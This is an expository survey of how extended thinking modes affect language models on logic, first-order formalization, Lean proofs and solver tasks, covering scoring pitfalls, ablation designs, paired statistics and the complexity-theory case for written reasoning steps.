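# How much extended thinking improves language models on logic and formalization tasks

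## Thinking modes, formal tasks and two ways to score them

Large language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate steps first. Most leading models now write the steps by default, and users wait and pay for the extra text. The benefit of these steps is easiest to measure on formal tasks, such as logic puzzles, machine-checked proofs and programs for constraint solvers, because a computer can check much of the output. The measurement can still mislead, since a formula with the wrong meaning sometimes leads to the right answer.

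### From a prompt to a setting

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to produce one without retraining by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The example's answer works through the sum (two cans make six balls, and five plus six is eleven), where an ordinary example would give only "11". The models then copied this pattern on new questions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, more than doubled for the largest models. On one-step problems the gain was very small or negative, and small models did worse than before because their chains were fluent but illogical.

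A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" to the question, let the model respond, and then fed the whole text back with a second prompt to get the final answer. With a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 31.3% to 52.4% on a puzzle about tracking three objects through a series of swaps. There was no such gain on commonsense questions.

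In both papers, the chain of thought came from prompting. That changed in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes as a specialized extension of the "think step by step" trick. The new element was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1's results kept improving with more of this training and with more time spent thinking on each question.

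The Chinese company DeepSeek published more of its method. Its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from rule-based rewards alone. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since revised), the rules checked whether the answer was right, by matching it to a key or running the code, and whether the output followed a set format. They did not check the steps in between. The model's text was hard to read and mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company therefore started the full model from thousands of readable examples and added further rounds of training. Such rewards favour any text that ends in a right answer, but it is not obvious that they also favour formulas with the right meaning.

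Developers then combined both behaviours in one model. A model has a thinking mode if it can write a separate reasoning text, called a trace, before answering, and a no-thinking mode if the same model can skip the trace. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains how the Chinese company Alibaba trained a model to do both, using a mixture of examples with traces and examples in which the space for the trace was empty. When a developer turns thinking off, the software writes an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's turn, and the model continues with its answer, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes. Both modes use the same weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed. Alibaba's team also found that a model with both modes could answer from an unfinished trace, which made it possible to set a thinking budget, a maximum number of tokens for the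 trace.

Many vendors have since moved from an on/off switch or a budget to a choice of levels. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Effort*, lists five levels from "low" to "max" and describes effort as a signal rather than a strict budget. Even at low effort, the models still think on sufficiently difficult problems. The setting affects tool calls and visible text as well as the thinking trace. Google introduced its own levels with Gemini 3, as announced in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025). Gemini 4 Neon has four levels, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026).

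Some models don't let users turn thinking off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that requests to disable thinking or set a fixed token budget return an error on these models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* rules out the effort level "none" for GPT-6 Astra but allows it for some cheaper models in the family. Google cautions that the "minimal" level, available on some Gemini 3 models, does not guarantee that thinking is off. Users can still turn thinking off in some models with downloadable weights. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort*, a hosting company's guide, lists "none" as a valid setting for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

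| Model | Control | Can thinking be off? | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | five effort levels | no | Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | five effort levels | yes, except at the top two | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | effort levels | no | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | six effort levels, from "none" | yes | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | three thinking levels | no | Google |
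| Gemini 2.5 Flash | budget of 0 to 24,576 tokens | yes | Google |
| Qwen3 | switch and token budget | yes | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | seven effort levels, from "none" | yes | Doubleword |

Researchers can compare different amounts of thinking in Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, but they cannot test these models without thinking. Clean on-off comparisons have to come from open-weight models and from older or smaller closed ones. Even with a thinking budget of zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash may write reasoning-style text in its visible answer, according to Google Cloud.

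Researchers often cannot read the reasoning trace. OpenAI, for example, shows developers only a summary of it, though it reports the number of tokens in the trace and bills for them. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, that number can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

### Four kinds of formal task

The simplest formal task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Han and colleagues' 2024 dataset, FOLIO, contains 487 short sets of premises, each with conclusions that are true, false or unknown given those premises. A model can do this task entirely in English and reply with one word.

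Behind the English there is usually a formula in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about things and their properties. It has names for individual things (Tom), predicates for properties and relations (Cat, Like), connectives such as "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and two quantifiers, "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, give the example "Tom likes every cat that is red":

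∀x((Cat(x) ∧ Red(x)) → Like(Tom, x))

In words: for any x, if x is a cat and x is red, then Tom likes x.

A second kind of task is to prove a statement that someone else has already written in formal language. Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code. A one-line example is

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

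The part before `:=` states that the order of addition does not matter for natural numbers. The part after it is the proof, which here refers to a fact in Lean's library. Lean checks every step mechanically. If it accepts the proof, the statement holds exactly as written, so nobody needs to check the proof by hand.

The third task is formalization, which means translating ordinary language into a formal language such as first-order logic, Lean or solver code. It is called autoformalization when a machine does it. Brunello and colleagues split the work into two steps. The translator first chooses a vocabulary, such as one predicate for "red cat" or separate predicates for "red" and "cat", and then writes a formula in that vocabulary. A model may do one of these steps well and the other badly.

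The fourth task is to write constraints for a solver. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program, such as Z3, that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. Given a whole number x with x > 3 and x < 5, it returns x = 4. If x must also be odd, it reports that no solution exists. On some hard inputs it stops without an answer. For a timetable or a seating puzzle, the model only has to describe the problem in code, and the solver searches for a solution. However, the solver works on the problem as coded, even if that differs from the one the user posed.

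### One wrong formula and its scores

A test can score the final answer or the formal text that led to it. The two scores can differ widely, as a small example shows. Every bird in the cage is yellow. Tweety is a bird in the cage. Is Tweety yellow?

Suppose that a model has to translate the two premises into first-order logic and a solver then draws the conclusion. The second premise is easy: Bird(Tweety) ∧ InCage(Tweety). For the first premise a correct translation is

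∀x((Bird(x) ∧ InCage(x)) → Yellow(x))

but a model might write this instead:

∀x(Bird(x) ∧ InCage(x) ∧ Yellow(x))

The only error is an "and" where the arrow should be, but the formula now means that everything that exists is a yellow bird in the cage.

Final-answer scoring marks an output correct when its last answer matches the key, whatever led to it. To get that answer, the solver tests whether the premises could hold while Tweety is not yellow. They could not, under either formula, so the answer is "yes" both times and both translations get full marks. (With the wrong formula the second premise is not even needed. If everything is yellow, so is Tweety.)

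Reasoning in plain English also sometimes reaches the right answer by luck, though perhaps not often in arithmetic. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in a correct number and found that two had reached it by coincidence. Lucky answers should be much more common on a test with three possible labels, where random guessing is right a third of the time.

A test exposes the wrong formula only if it contains the right question. If the premises also include "Rex is a dog" and the question is whether Rex is yellow, the correct translation leaves the answer unknown, while the wrong one yields "yes". If the added premise is instead that Rex is not a bird, the wrong formula contradicts the premises. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the solver would confirm both that Tweety is yellow and that Tweety is not. A final-answer score for a translation therefore depends a good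 deal on which questions the test includes.

This scoring can also be too harsh. In FOLIO's translation task, a story passes if the translated premises lead to the labelled verdict on the conclusion. Brunello and colleagues call this a poor proxy for translation quality, since a story with one bad sentence can get the same zero as a story in which every sentence is wrong. They also note that published estimates diverge widely. GPT-4 scored roughly 52% on FOLIO's test without examples in the prompt, and around 80% on MALLS, a rival benchmark which compares formulas directly using its own measure. The two benchmarks also use different sentences, so the gap is not all due to scoring, but we can't tell from these two numbers how well GPT-4 translates.

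Scoring the formal text itself can mean checking its form or its meaning. The compile rate is the share of outputs that the formal system accepts as well formed. An output fails if it is missing a bracket or gives a predicate the wrong number of arguments. Both Tweety formulas pass. The compile rate is easy to compute, and a low one is certainly a bad sign, but any number of the outputs that compile may still have the wrong meaning.

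Semantic equivalence is the demanding test: two formal expressions are equivalent if they have the same meaning, which a solver can check by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false. For the Tweety formulas such a situation is easy to find. Let the world contain Tweety, yellow and in the cage, and a wooden perch. The correct formula is true there and the wrong one is false, because the perch is not a bird. Meanwhile a translation that looks quite different,

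∀x(¬(Bird(x) ∧ InCage(x)) ∨ Yellow(x))

passes, because no situation separates it from the correct formula.

This test needs a trusted reference formula, and both formulas must use the same vocabulary. If a model writes CagedBird(x) where the reference has Bird(x) ∧ InCage(x), the solver can't connect the symbols, and a good translation fails. Brunello and colleagues avoid this by giving the model a list of predicates with their meanings. This makes the comparison straightforward, but the test no longer covers the choice of vocabulary. Equivalence is even harder to check for statements in Lean.

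Pass@k, another measure used throughout the literature, is the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of solving any given problem, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 83%, since all five attempts fail only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time. For Lean proofs, pass@5 fairly describes what a user gets from five attempts, because Lean can check which attempt worked. A user who wants a sentence translated has no reference formula to check the candidates against, so five translations that include a good one may be little better than a guess.

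Extra thinking could change any one of these scores without changing the others. It might help a model conclude that Tweety is yellow without correcting the faulty formula. It might repair a missing bracket but leave the "and" in place. Or it might replace the "and" with an arrow, an improvement that would not change the final-answer score on this question. So when a model does better with thinking switched on, the improvement could be in the answer, the syntax of the formal text, or its meaning.

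## How the effect of thinking is isolated

An experimenter can credit an improvement to thinking only if nothing else changed. A reasoning-mode ablation changes only whether, or how long, a model thinks, and measures the change in performance. In many published comparisons, something else changes too. The table lists five common designs, from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What stays the same | What may change besides the trace |
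|---|---|---|
| One model with a thinking switch | weights, question | length and style of the visible answer |
| Empty thinking block forced on a model without a switch | weights, question | the format, which may be unfamiliar to the model |
| Low against high effort | weights, question | tool calls and visible text; some thinking remains at low effort |
| Reasoning model against a sibling | question, sometimes the base model | the training |
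| "Think step by step" prompt | weights, question | the wording; the model may reason without the prompt |

### Five designs

When a model has a switch for turning thinking on and off, the two conditions can differ by as little as a few formatting tokens. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) used such a switch to compare the two modes of Qwen3 at five sizes. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same switch to study how models interpret "some" and "or".

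Comparing the same model with thinking on and off measures how much the trace helps a model that has already learned to reason. It doesn't measure what the model gained from that training, so a model with thinking off is a poor substitute for one that never learned to think. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three models from the same base: one on examples with traces, one on examples without, and one on a mixture. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the mixed model scored 86.1% with thinking on and 77.4% with it off, a gain of about 9 points. The model trained only with traces scored 86.7% and the one trained only without them scored 53.1%, a difference of about 34 points.

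Some reasoning models have no setting that turns thinking off. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) got around this by starting the model's reply with a closed thinking block that contained only the words "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then continued with its solution. This works on any model with downloadable weights, but the model may not have been trained on such blocks, and the unfamiliar format can itself hurt performance. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested for this with a model that had to decide whether to intervene in a situation. Without its reasoning, the model intervened almost every time. Replacing the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions. Part of the trace's apparent value therefore came from keeping the format familiar.

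Models that always think can only be tested by comparing effort levels. This measures the benefit of more thinking over less, which could be small even if the first few hundred tokens of thinking help a great deal. Other settings also often change with effort. In *DecisionPivot* (2026), the model GLM-5.3 got 81.5% of contrasting pairs of cases right at its lowest setting and 93.5% at a higher one. But the higher setting also had a larger output limit and a different sampling method, and the lowest setting still involved some hidden reasoning, so it is unclear how much of this large difference came from the extra thinking.

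Comparing a reasoning model with a related chat model does not isolate the effect of thinking, because the two also differ in training. Such comparisons had suggested that reasoning made models worse at "warm restraint", a quality of conversation. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tested this by switching thinking on and off in 11 models while keeping their weights fixed. With thinking on, none got significantly worse and three got significantly better.

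Comparing a model with and without a chain-of-thought prompt keeps the weights fixed, but it is the weakest design for current models. Many recent models write out steps unasked, so both conditions contain a chain of thought. For a model trained to think, the prompt usually adds little or no accuracy and makes responses much slower. A result near zero therefore shows that the prompt had little effect, but it is almost no evidence about the effect of reasoning. The prompt can also reduce accuracy, as in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), where Llama 3.1 fell from 30.0% to 27.4%. In the same paper, Qwen3's thinking variant beat the standard one by about 5 points. The paper discusses both results as tests of reasoning, but they come from different interventions on different models.

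### Reasoning in the visible answer

Turning thinking off removes the thinking trace, but the model can still reason in the text the user sees. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, had another model judge whether this text contained an actual step of inference. With thinking off, 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's replies to open-ended mathematics questions contained one. Wang and colleagues found such steps in 92% to 100% of replies from three sizes of Qwen3 on hard mathematics and science questions.

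Related models sold as non-thinking can also reason at length before answering, so using one as the baseline may not isolate the effect of thinking. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, describes a later Qwen3 "Instruct" model that scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME, a mathematics contest, than the first Qwen3 version with thinking turned off. The later model wrote thousands of tokens of hesitation and partial attempts before answering.

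How much a model reasons in its visible reply depends on the kind of answer it has to give. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same mathematics questions in three forms, always with thinking off. The model reasoned visibly in 37% of replies when it only had to accept or reject a proposed answer, in 87% when it chose from a list, and in 90% when it had to produce the answer itself. On general yes-or-no questions, the rate across models was only about 5%. The rate for a deduction puzzle with a one-word answer is probably somewhere in between. On open-ended tasks, comparing thinking on with thinking off often means comparing long reasoning with short reasoning.

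A stricter instruction gives a baseline with less reasoning in it. When Lei and colleagues told the models to answer "directly without any reasoning", the share of open-ended replies with visible reasoning fell from 99.7% to 62%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Most of that drop presumably comes from the loss of written reasoning. An ordinary comparison of thinking on and off misses this effect, so a small gap between the two modes may only mean that the model reasoned in its reply when thinking was off.

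### Token limits and the price of thinking

Leaked reasoning and tight output limits both make thinking look less useful than it is. Many experiments set one limit for the reasoning trace and the answer combined, so the model produces no answer if the trace uses up the limit.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured this with Qwen3-8B (the "8B" stands for 8 billion weights) on GSM8K. With a cap of 512 tokens, the model scored 93.1% without thinking and 56.9% with it. Only 37.4% of the thinking replies finished in time. Of these, 99.0% were right, against 31.8% of the replies that hit the cap. The overall score is the weighted average of the two groups:

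0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% ≈ 56.9%

The 99.0% overstates the model's accuracy, since a model tends to finish early on easy problems. Still, the thinking and non-thinking modes scored the same once the cap reached 2,048 tokens, so the low score came mostly from the cap. Larger models can need a higher cap. Even at 4,096 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.5% with thinking and 98.0% without.

Truncation probably affects formal output more than arithmetic. Nie and colleagues could often recover a number from an unfinished reply, but an incomplete Lean theorem doesn't compile. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), two Qwen3.5 models lost up to 99% of their thinking-mode outputs by hitting the token limit or repeating themselves endlessly. Dropping such outputs would instead bias the result in favor of thinking, because the easy items would remain. Separate token limits for the reasoning trace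 and the answer are a better remedy.

Even with a generous token limit, thinking uses more tokens than answering directly, and a model could use those extra tokens for several short attempts instead. Ma and colleagues compared these two approaches on problems that included two sets of formal proofs, MiniF2F and ProofNet. On those two sets, the model did about as well with the dummy thinking block as with full thinking, and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. If thinking makes a reply four times as long, it is fair to compare one attempt with thinking to four attempts without it. As with pass@k, this only holds when something can pick out the good attempt. Otherwise the user has to rely on a vote or on the model's own confidence.

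### Gains and losses behind an average

Even a well-run ablation can mislead if it reports only one average. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested models as filters that flag unsafe text or answers unsupported by their sources. Thinking generally raised accuracy. But a filter that raises many false alarms is useless, so the researchers also measured how much each model caught when it could flag no more than 1% of harmless items. At that limit, a version of Llama-3-8B trained for the safety task caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without thinking and only 13.8% with it.

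The model's confidence explains this result. A filter assigns each text a probability of being unsafe, and the operator reduces false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a text. Thinking pushed these probabilities towards 0 or 1, even when the model was wrong. For one harmless text, the probability rose from 9% to 99%. A threshold high enough to let that text through also lets through many unsafe texts.

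Thinking helped, however, on CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19. The reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of bad answers with thinking on, while making few false alarms, and 26.6% with thinking off. The effect also depends on how confidence is measured. When QwQ-32B stated its confidence as a number on the safety task, thinking raised the catch rate from 10.0% to 15.5%. When the researchers used its token probabilities instead, thinking lowered the catch rate from 30.6% to 16.8%, which is still higher than either result from stated confidence.

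Senthil Kumar found that thinking changed the results on many individual prompts while changing overall accuracy only slightly. He tested Qwen3 models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas" or an exact number of words. Thinking lowered scores by 0.55 to 3.52 points, depending on the model's size, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass. For the 14-billion-parameter model, 4.8% of prompts improved and 5.4% got worse.

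Thinking helped models follow instructions that require a plan for the whole text, such as a word count, but made them worse at following instructions that one stray character can break, such as a ban on commas. Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern needed a test on other models. The same split appeared in all four of the Tencent Hunyuan models tested, even though three of them did better overall with thinking. The loss on the second group shrank from 8.5 points to about 2 when he compared only answers of similar length, so longer answers explain much of it.

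A formula or solver program needs a sound plan and exact syntax. Thinking could plausibly improve its meaning but introduce syntax errors, so the average score might barely change.

### Measuring the effect

The basic measure is accuracy with thinking minus accuracy without, on the same items. Call an item "gained" if the model gets it right only with thinking, and "lost" if it gets it right only without. For n items,

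effect = (gained − lost) / n

Items with the same result in both modes cancel out. The standard error, which describes how much the effect would vary from one sample of items to another, is approximately

√(gained + lost − (gained − lost)²/n) / n

In a hypothetical test of 100 logic problems, a model solves 60 without thinking. With thinking, it solves 12 that it had missed and misses 8 that it had solved, for a total of 64. The effect is +4 points, with a standard error of √(20 − 0.16)/100, or about 4.5 points. The 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from roughly −5 to +13 points, so the data are consistent with a useful gain, no gain or a modest loss.

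McNemar's test is an exact version of this reasoning that uses only the 20 items that changed. If thinking made no difference overall, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses give a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) applies this test to thinking conditions in code generation and also reports the difference in points and an interval.

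Pairing the scores by problem makes the comparison more precise because some problems are hard in either mode. If the scores of 60 and 64 came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be 6.9 points instead of 4.5. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the paired difference with its own interval. Separate error bars can overlap even when the difference is real. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), the bars for GPT-6 Astra at low and maximum effort overlapped, although the gain was clearly above zero.

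Small tests are a common weakness. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest effect that a paired test would detect four times out of five. If 20% of items change, as in the invented example, that effect is about 12.5 points for a test with 100 items. Detecting a 4-point gain would take about 980 items. Even Senthil Kumar's 541 prompts are few by this measure. By the formula above, the interval for his largest drop, 3.52 points, just reaches zero, though all five sizes of Qwen3 moved in the same direction, which supports his case.

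A model may change its answers between two runs in the same mode, so some of the changes between modes are unrelated to thinking. Running each mode several times shows how many. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging these repeats in a paired comparison can reveal differences several times smaller than could be detected without averaging. *Instability Floors* (2026) notes that a test of the average can miss real effects when gains and losses cancel out, while a count of changed answers ignores the direction of each change. Gained and lost items should therefore be reported separately.

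A reader can check most of this with a few questions:

- Did both conditions use the same weights, prompt and sampling settings?
- With thinking off, how long were the visible answers, and did they contain reasoning?
- How many outputs hit the token cap, and how did the researchers score them?
- What would several short attempts have achieved with the same number of tokens?
- How many items did thinking gain, how many did it lose, and does the interval for the difference include zero?
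- Did the score test the final answer, the syntax or the meaning?

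## Why writing out steps helps: computation in sequence

Extended thinking probably helps partly because it lets a model do more sequential steps before it answers. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it has to answer in one word, it can do only a limited number of steps first. Each token it writes before the answer gives it another round of computation.

### A fixed number of layers per token

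Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the design formally. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates all the lists at once. In a step called attention, each position takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, and a small calculation then changes each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into the next token.

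Developers fix the number of layers when they design a model, so the model uses the same number for easy and hard questions. Each layer can process thousands of positions in parallel, but a step that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. In a model with 40 layers, a chain of dependent results can pass through at most 40 layers before the model has to produce a token.

Writing out a token gets around this limit. The model adds the token to its input and runs the whole stack of layers again, so a result from the top layer re-enters at the bottom. A 40-layer model that writes 100 tokens can send a chain of results through up to 4,000 layers. The token's content matters because top-layer results can return to the bottom only through the written token.

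### Five cups and eight swaps

Five cups stand in a row, in order from A to E. Someone makes eight swaps, one after another, each time exchanging the cups in two positions. Where does cup A end up?

| Swap | Positions | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | C E D B A |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | C D E B A |
| 6 | 1 and 5 | A D E B C |
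| 7 | 4 and 5 | A D E C B |
| 8 | 1 and 3 | E D A C B |

Cup A ends up in position 3. To write each row of the right-hand column, a model needs only the previous order and the next swap. Each row takes the same small computation, so the layers that can handle swap 8 can also handle swap 800. However, the method uses extra tokens, and an error in one row carries into all the rows below it. If a model gets each row right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it gets through 100 swaps without error only about 37% of the time.

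A model that has to name the position immediately must do all the work in a single pass. If it used a layer or more for each swap, it would run out of layers on a long list. It could use fewer by merging neighbouring swaps. Swaps 1 and 2 together send the cup in position 1 to position 5, the one in 5 to 2, and the one in 2 to 1, whichever cups those are. With eight swaps, the model could do four such merges in parallel, then combine the results in pairs, then combine the last two, which takes three rounds. A list of 1,000 swaps would take ten.

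Even at four layers per round, a 40-layer model could in principle track 1,000 swaps in one pass, so limited depth alone doesn't explain why models fail on short lists. The model also has to learn the merging method during training, which isn't guaranteed. Without written steps, the version of GPT-3 that Kojima and colleagues tested did about as well as guessing when tracking only three objects.

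### What the theorems prove

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that a shallow circuit can solve. If it can write out enough steps first, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve when, as the input length n grows, their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³. The gates are "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. AC0 is defined the same way but without majority gates. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary program can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

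Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results for transformers whose number of layers stays constant as n grows. In the table, precision is the number of bits used for each number inside the model.

| Written steps | Precision | Attention | Problems the models can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, or up to about log n | constant | softmax | only problems in AC0 |
| none, or up to about log n | about log n | softmax | only problems in TC0 |
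| about n | about log n | average-hard | only problems solvable in about n² time |
| polynomial in n | about log n | average-hard | exactly the problems in P |

Real models use softmax attention, which gives every available position some weight. Average-hard attention is an idealization that averages over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. Precision of about log n bits is a small amount, since log n is about 18 for an input of 256,000 tokens. With a constant number of bits, a model can't spread its attention evenly over a long enough input.

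The TC0 limit follows from converting a transformer into a circuit. Each operation in a layer can be replaced with a small circuit that does the same thing. Averaging over n positions requires majority gates, and the other operations need nothing stronger. Joining the circuits for all the layers gives a circuit of constant depth, because the number of layers is constant.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves the result for P by having a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: its state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The transformer has no tape, so it uses these tokens as memory to work out what the current cell holds. It adds up all past moves to find the machine's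 position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol from that step.

The problems a model can solve depend on how many steps it writes. If it writes only about log n steps for an input of n tokens, or roughly ten for 1,000 tokens, it stays inside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal show that with a number of steps proportional to n, transformers can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve in one reading of the input. Tracking the cups is such a problem, because five cups have only 120 possible orders. The theory therefore suggests that a trace has to grow with the problem, and that a few words of reasoning won't be enough for a long list of swaps.

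Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result for transformers with constant precision in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A model's depth limits how many computations it can do in sequence, but writing out T steps raises that number to T. If T is polynomial in the input length n, transformers can solve any problem that polynomial-size circuits can solve. This class of problems, P/poly, includes all of P.

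### The gap between TC0 and P

Kolaitis and Sengupta note that transformers are known to be strictly more powerful with written steps than without. How much more powerful they are at log precision depends partly on an unproved conjecture. Everything in TC0 is also in P, and most theorists believe that P is larger, but this was still unproved in August 2026, when their survey appeared. If the two classes are equal, a single pass might in principle be enough for every problem in P, at least for a transformer whose lists of numbers can grow with the input. At constant precision, the advantage of written steps is proven, because majority is outside AC0 and a model that writes enough steps can compute it.

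In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical constraints, takes exponential time in the worst case, and researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. It is a different conjecture from the one about TC0 and P, but its refutation is a reason not to treat widely believed conjectures as proved.

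In November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of algebraic computation. Fortnow calls it the year's most important result in the field so far. But he writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the same blog, that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes.

If the usual conjectures hold, a model cannot do some ordinary tasks in a single pass. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. The same task arises in logic puzzles, because a list of rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C" is a network with arrows. Deciding whether A implies Z means checking whether a path leads from A to Z.

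These theorems don't predict the length at which a particular model will fail, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and a real model has a fixed context window. They also concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limits therefore apply to anything a transformer could learn, but the positive results don't show that training will teach a model to use its steps well.

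### What this predicts for formal tasks

The theory suggests two predictions about thinking on and off. Both are inferences, since the theorems don't mention Lean, first-order logic or thinking modes.

Tasks with long chains of dependent steps should gain the most from thinking, and translating a single sentence should gain less. A deduction puzzle may need twenty conclusions, each resting on the one before, even though its answer is a single word. To translate "Tom likes every cat that is red", a model has to choose predicates, pick a quantifier and put the implication arrow in the right place. These choices affect each other, but the chain is short, and one pass through the model may well be deep enough.

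This prediction could fail because a trace is useful for more than long chains. A model could use it to list two readings of an ambiguous sentence, or to test a draft formula against a small situation, like the cage with a wooden perch in it. If thinking helps a lot with single sentences, sequential depth is probably not the reason.

The other prediction is that switching thinking off removes only part of a model's reasoning when it writes a long proof or program, because the output itself provides sequential steps. Many Lean proofs establish intermediate facts line by line, and later lines refer to earlier ones. Writing a 500-token proof takes 500 passes through the model's layers, with or without a thinking trace before it, compared with a single pass for a one-word answer if the model writes nothing else.

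Output tokens are less flexible than trace tokens, though. In its trace, a model can try an approach, abandon it and start again. In a proof, a wrong line usually makes the whole attempt fail, and the opening lines commit the model to a strategy before it has worked out the rest. Thinking should therefore still help with proofs, mostly with planning. Solver programs may need an even shorter chain of dependent steps, because many constraints can be written in any order and the solver does the long search. On such tasks, a small gap between thinking on and off would not rule out a large benefit from writing things out.

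### Revealing a trace bit by bit

All this assumes that the content of the trace improves the model's answers. The extra text might instead help because of its length or familiar style. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, using five models with downloadable weights, three from the Qwen3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each model first wrote a full trace for a multiple-choice question. The researchers then cut the trace after 10%, 20% and so on, gave each partial trace back to the model, closed the thinking block and made the model answer with a single letter.

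Accuracy rose as the models saw more of their own traces. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 hard science questions with four options each, the models scored 30.8% to 42.3% with no trace and 49.0% to 73.1% with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions from many subjects, they scored 40.4% to 50.4% with no trace and 61.1% to 79.4% with the full trace. To find out why, the researchers replaced the trace with other text of the same length.

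| Text in place of the trace | Change in accuracy compared with no trace (points) |
|---|---|
| the model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| the same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| a trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

The length and style of a reasoning trace don't explain why it helps. Random text of the same length had almost no effect, and a well-formed trace about the wrong question usually made results worse. Shuffling the words in a trace removed most of the benefit, as expected if later steps build on earlier ones.

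The rise in accuracy alone is weaker evidence for computation in sequence than it looks. Accuracy rose fastest between 60% and 100% of the trace, and by then many traces have presumably stated an answer that the model can copy. The answer still had to be computed somewhere, and the same models often couldn't compute it without a trace. But this experiment can't show which part of the trace was responsible, or whether the trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Neither test consists of logic puzzles, so the gain may differ in size on formal tasks.

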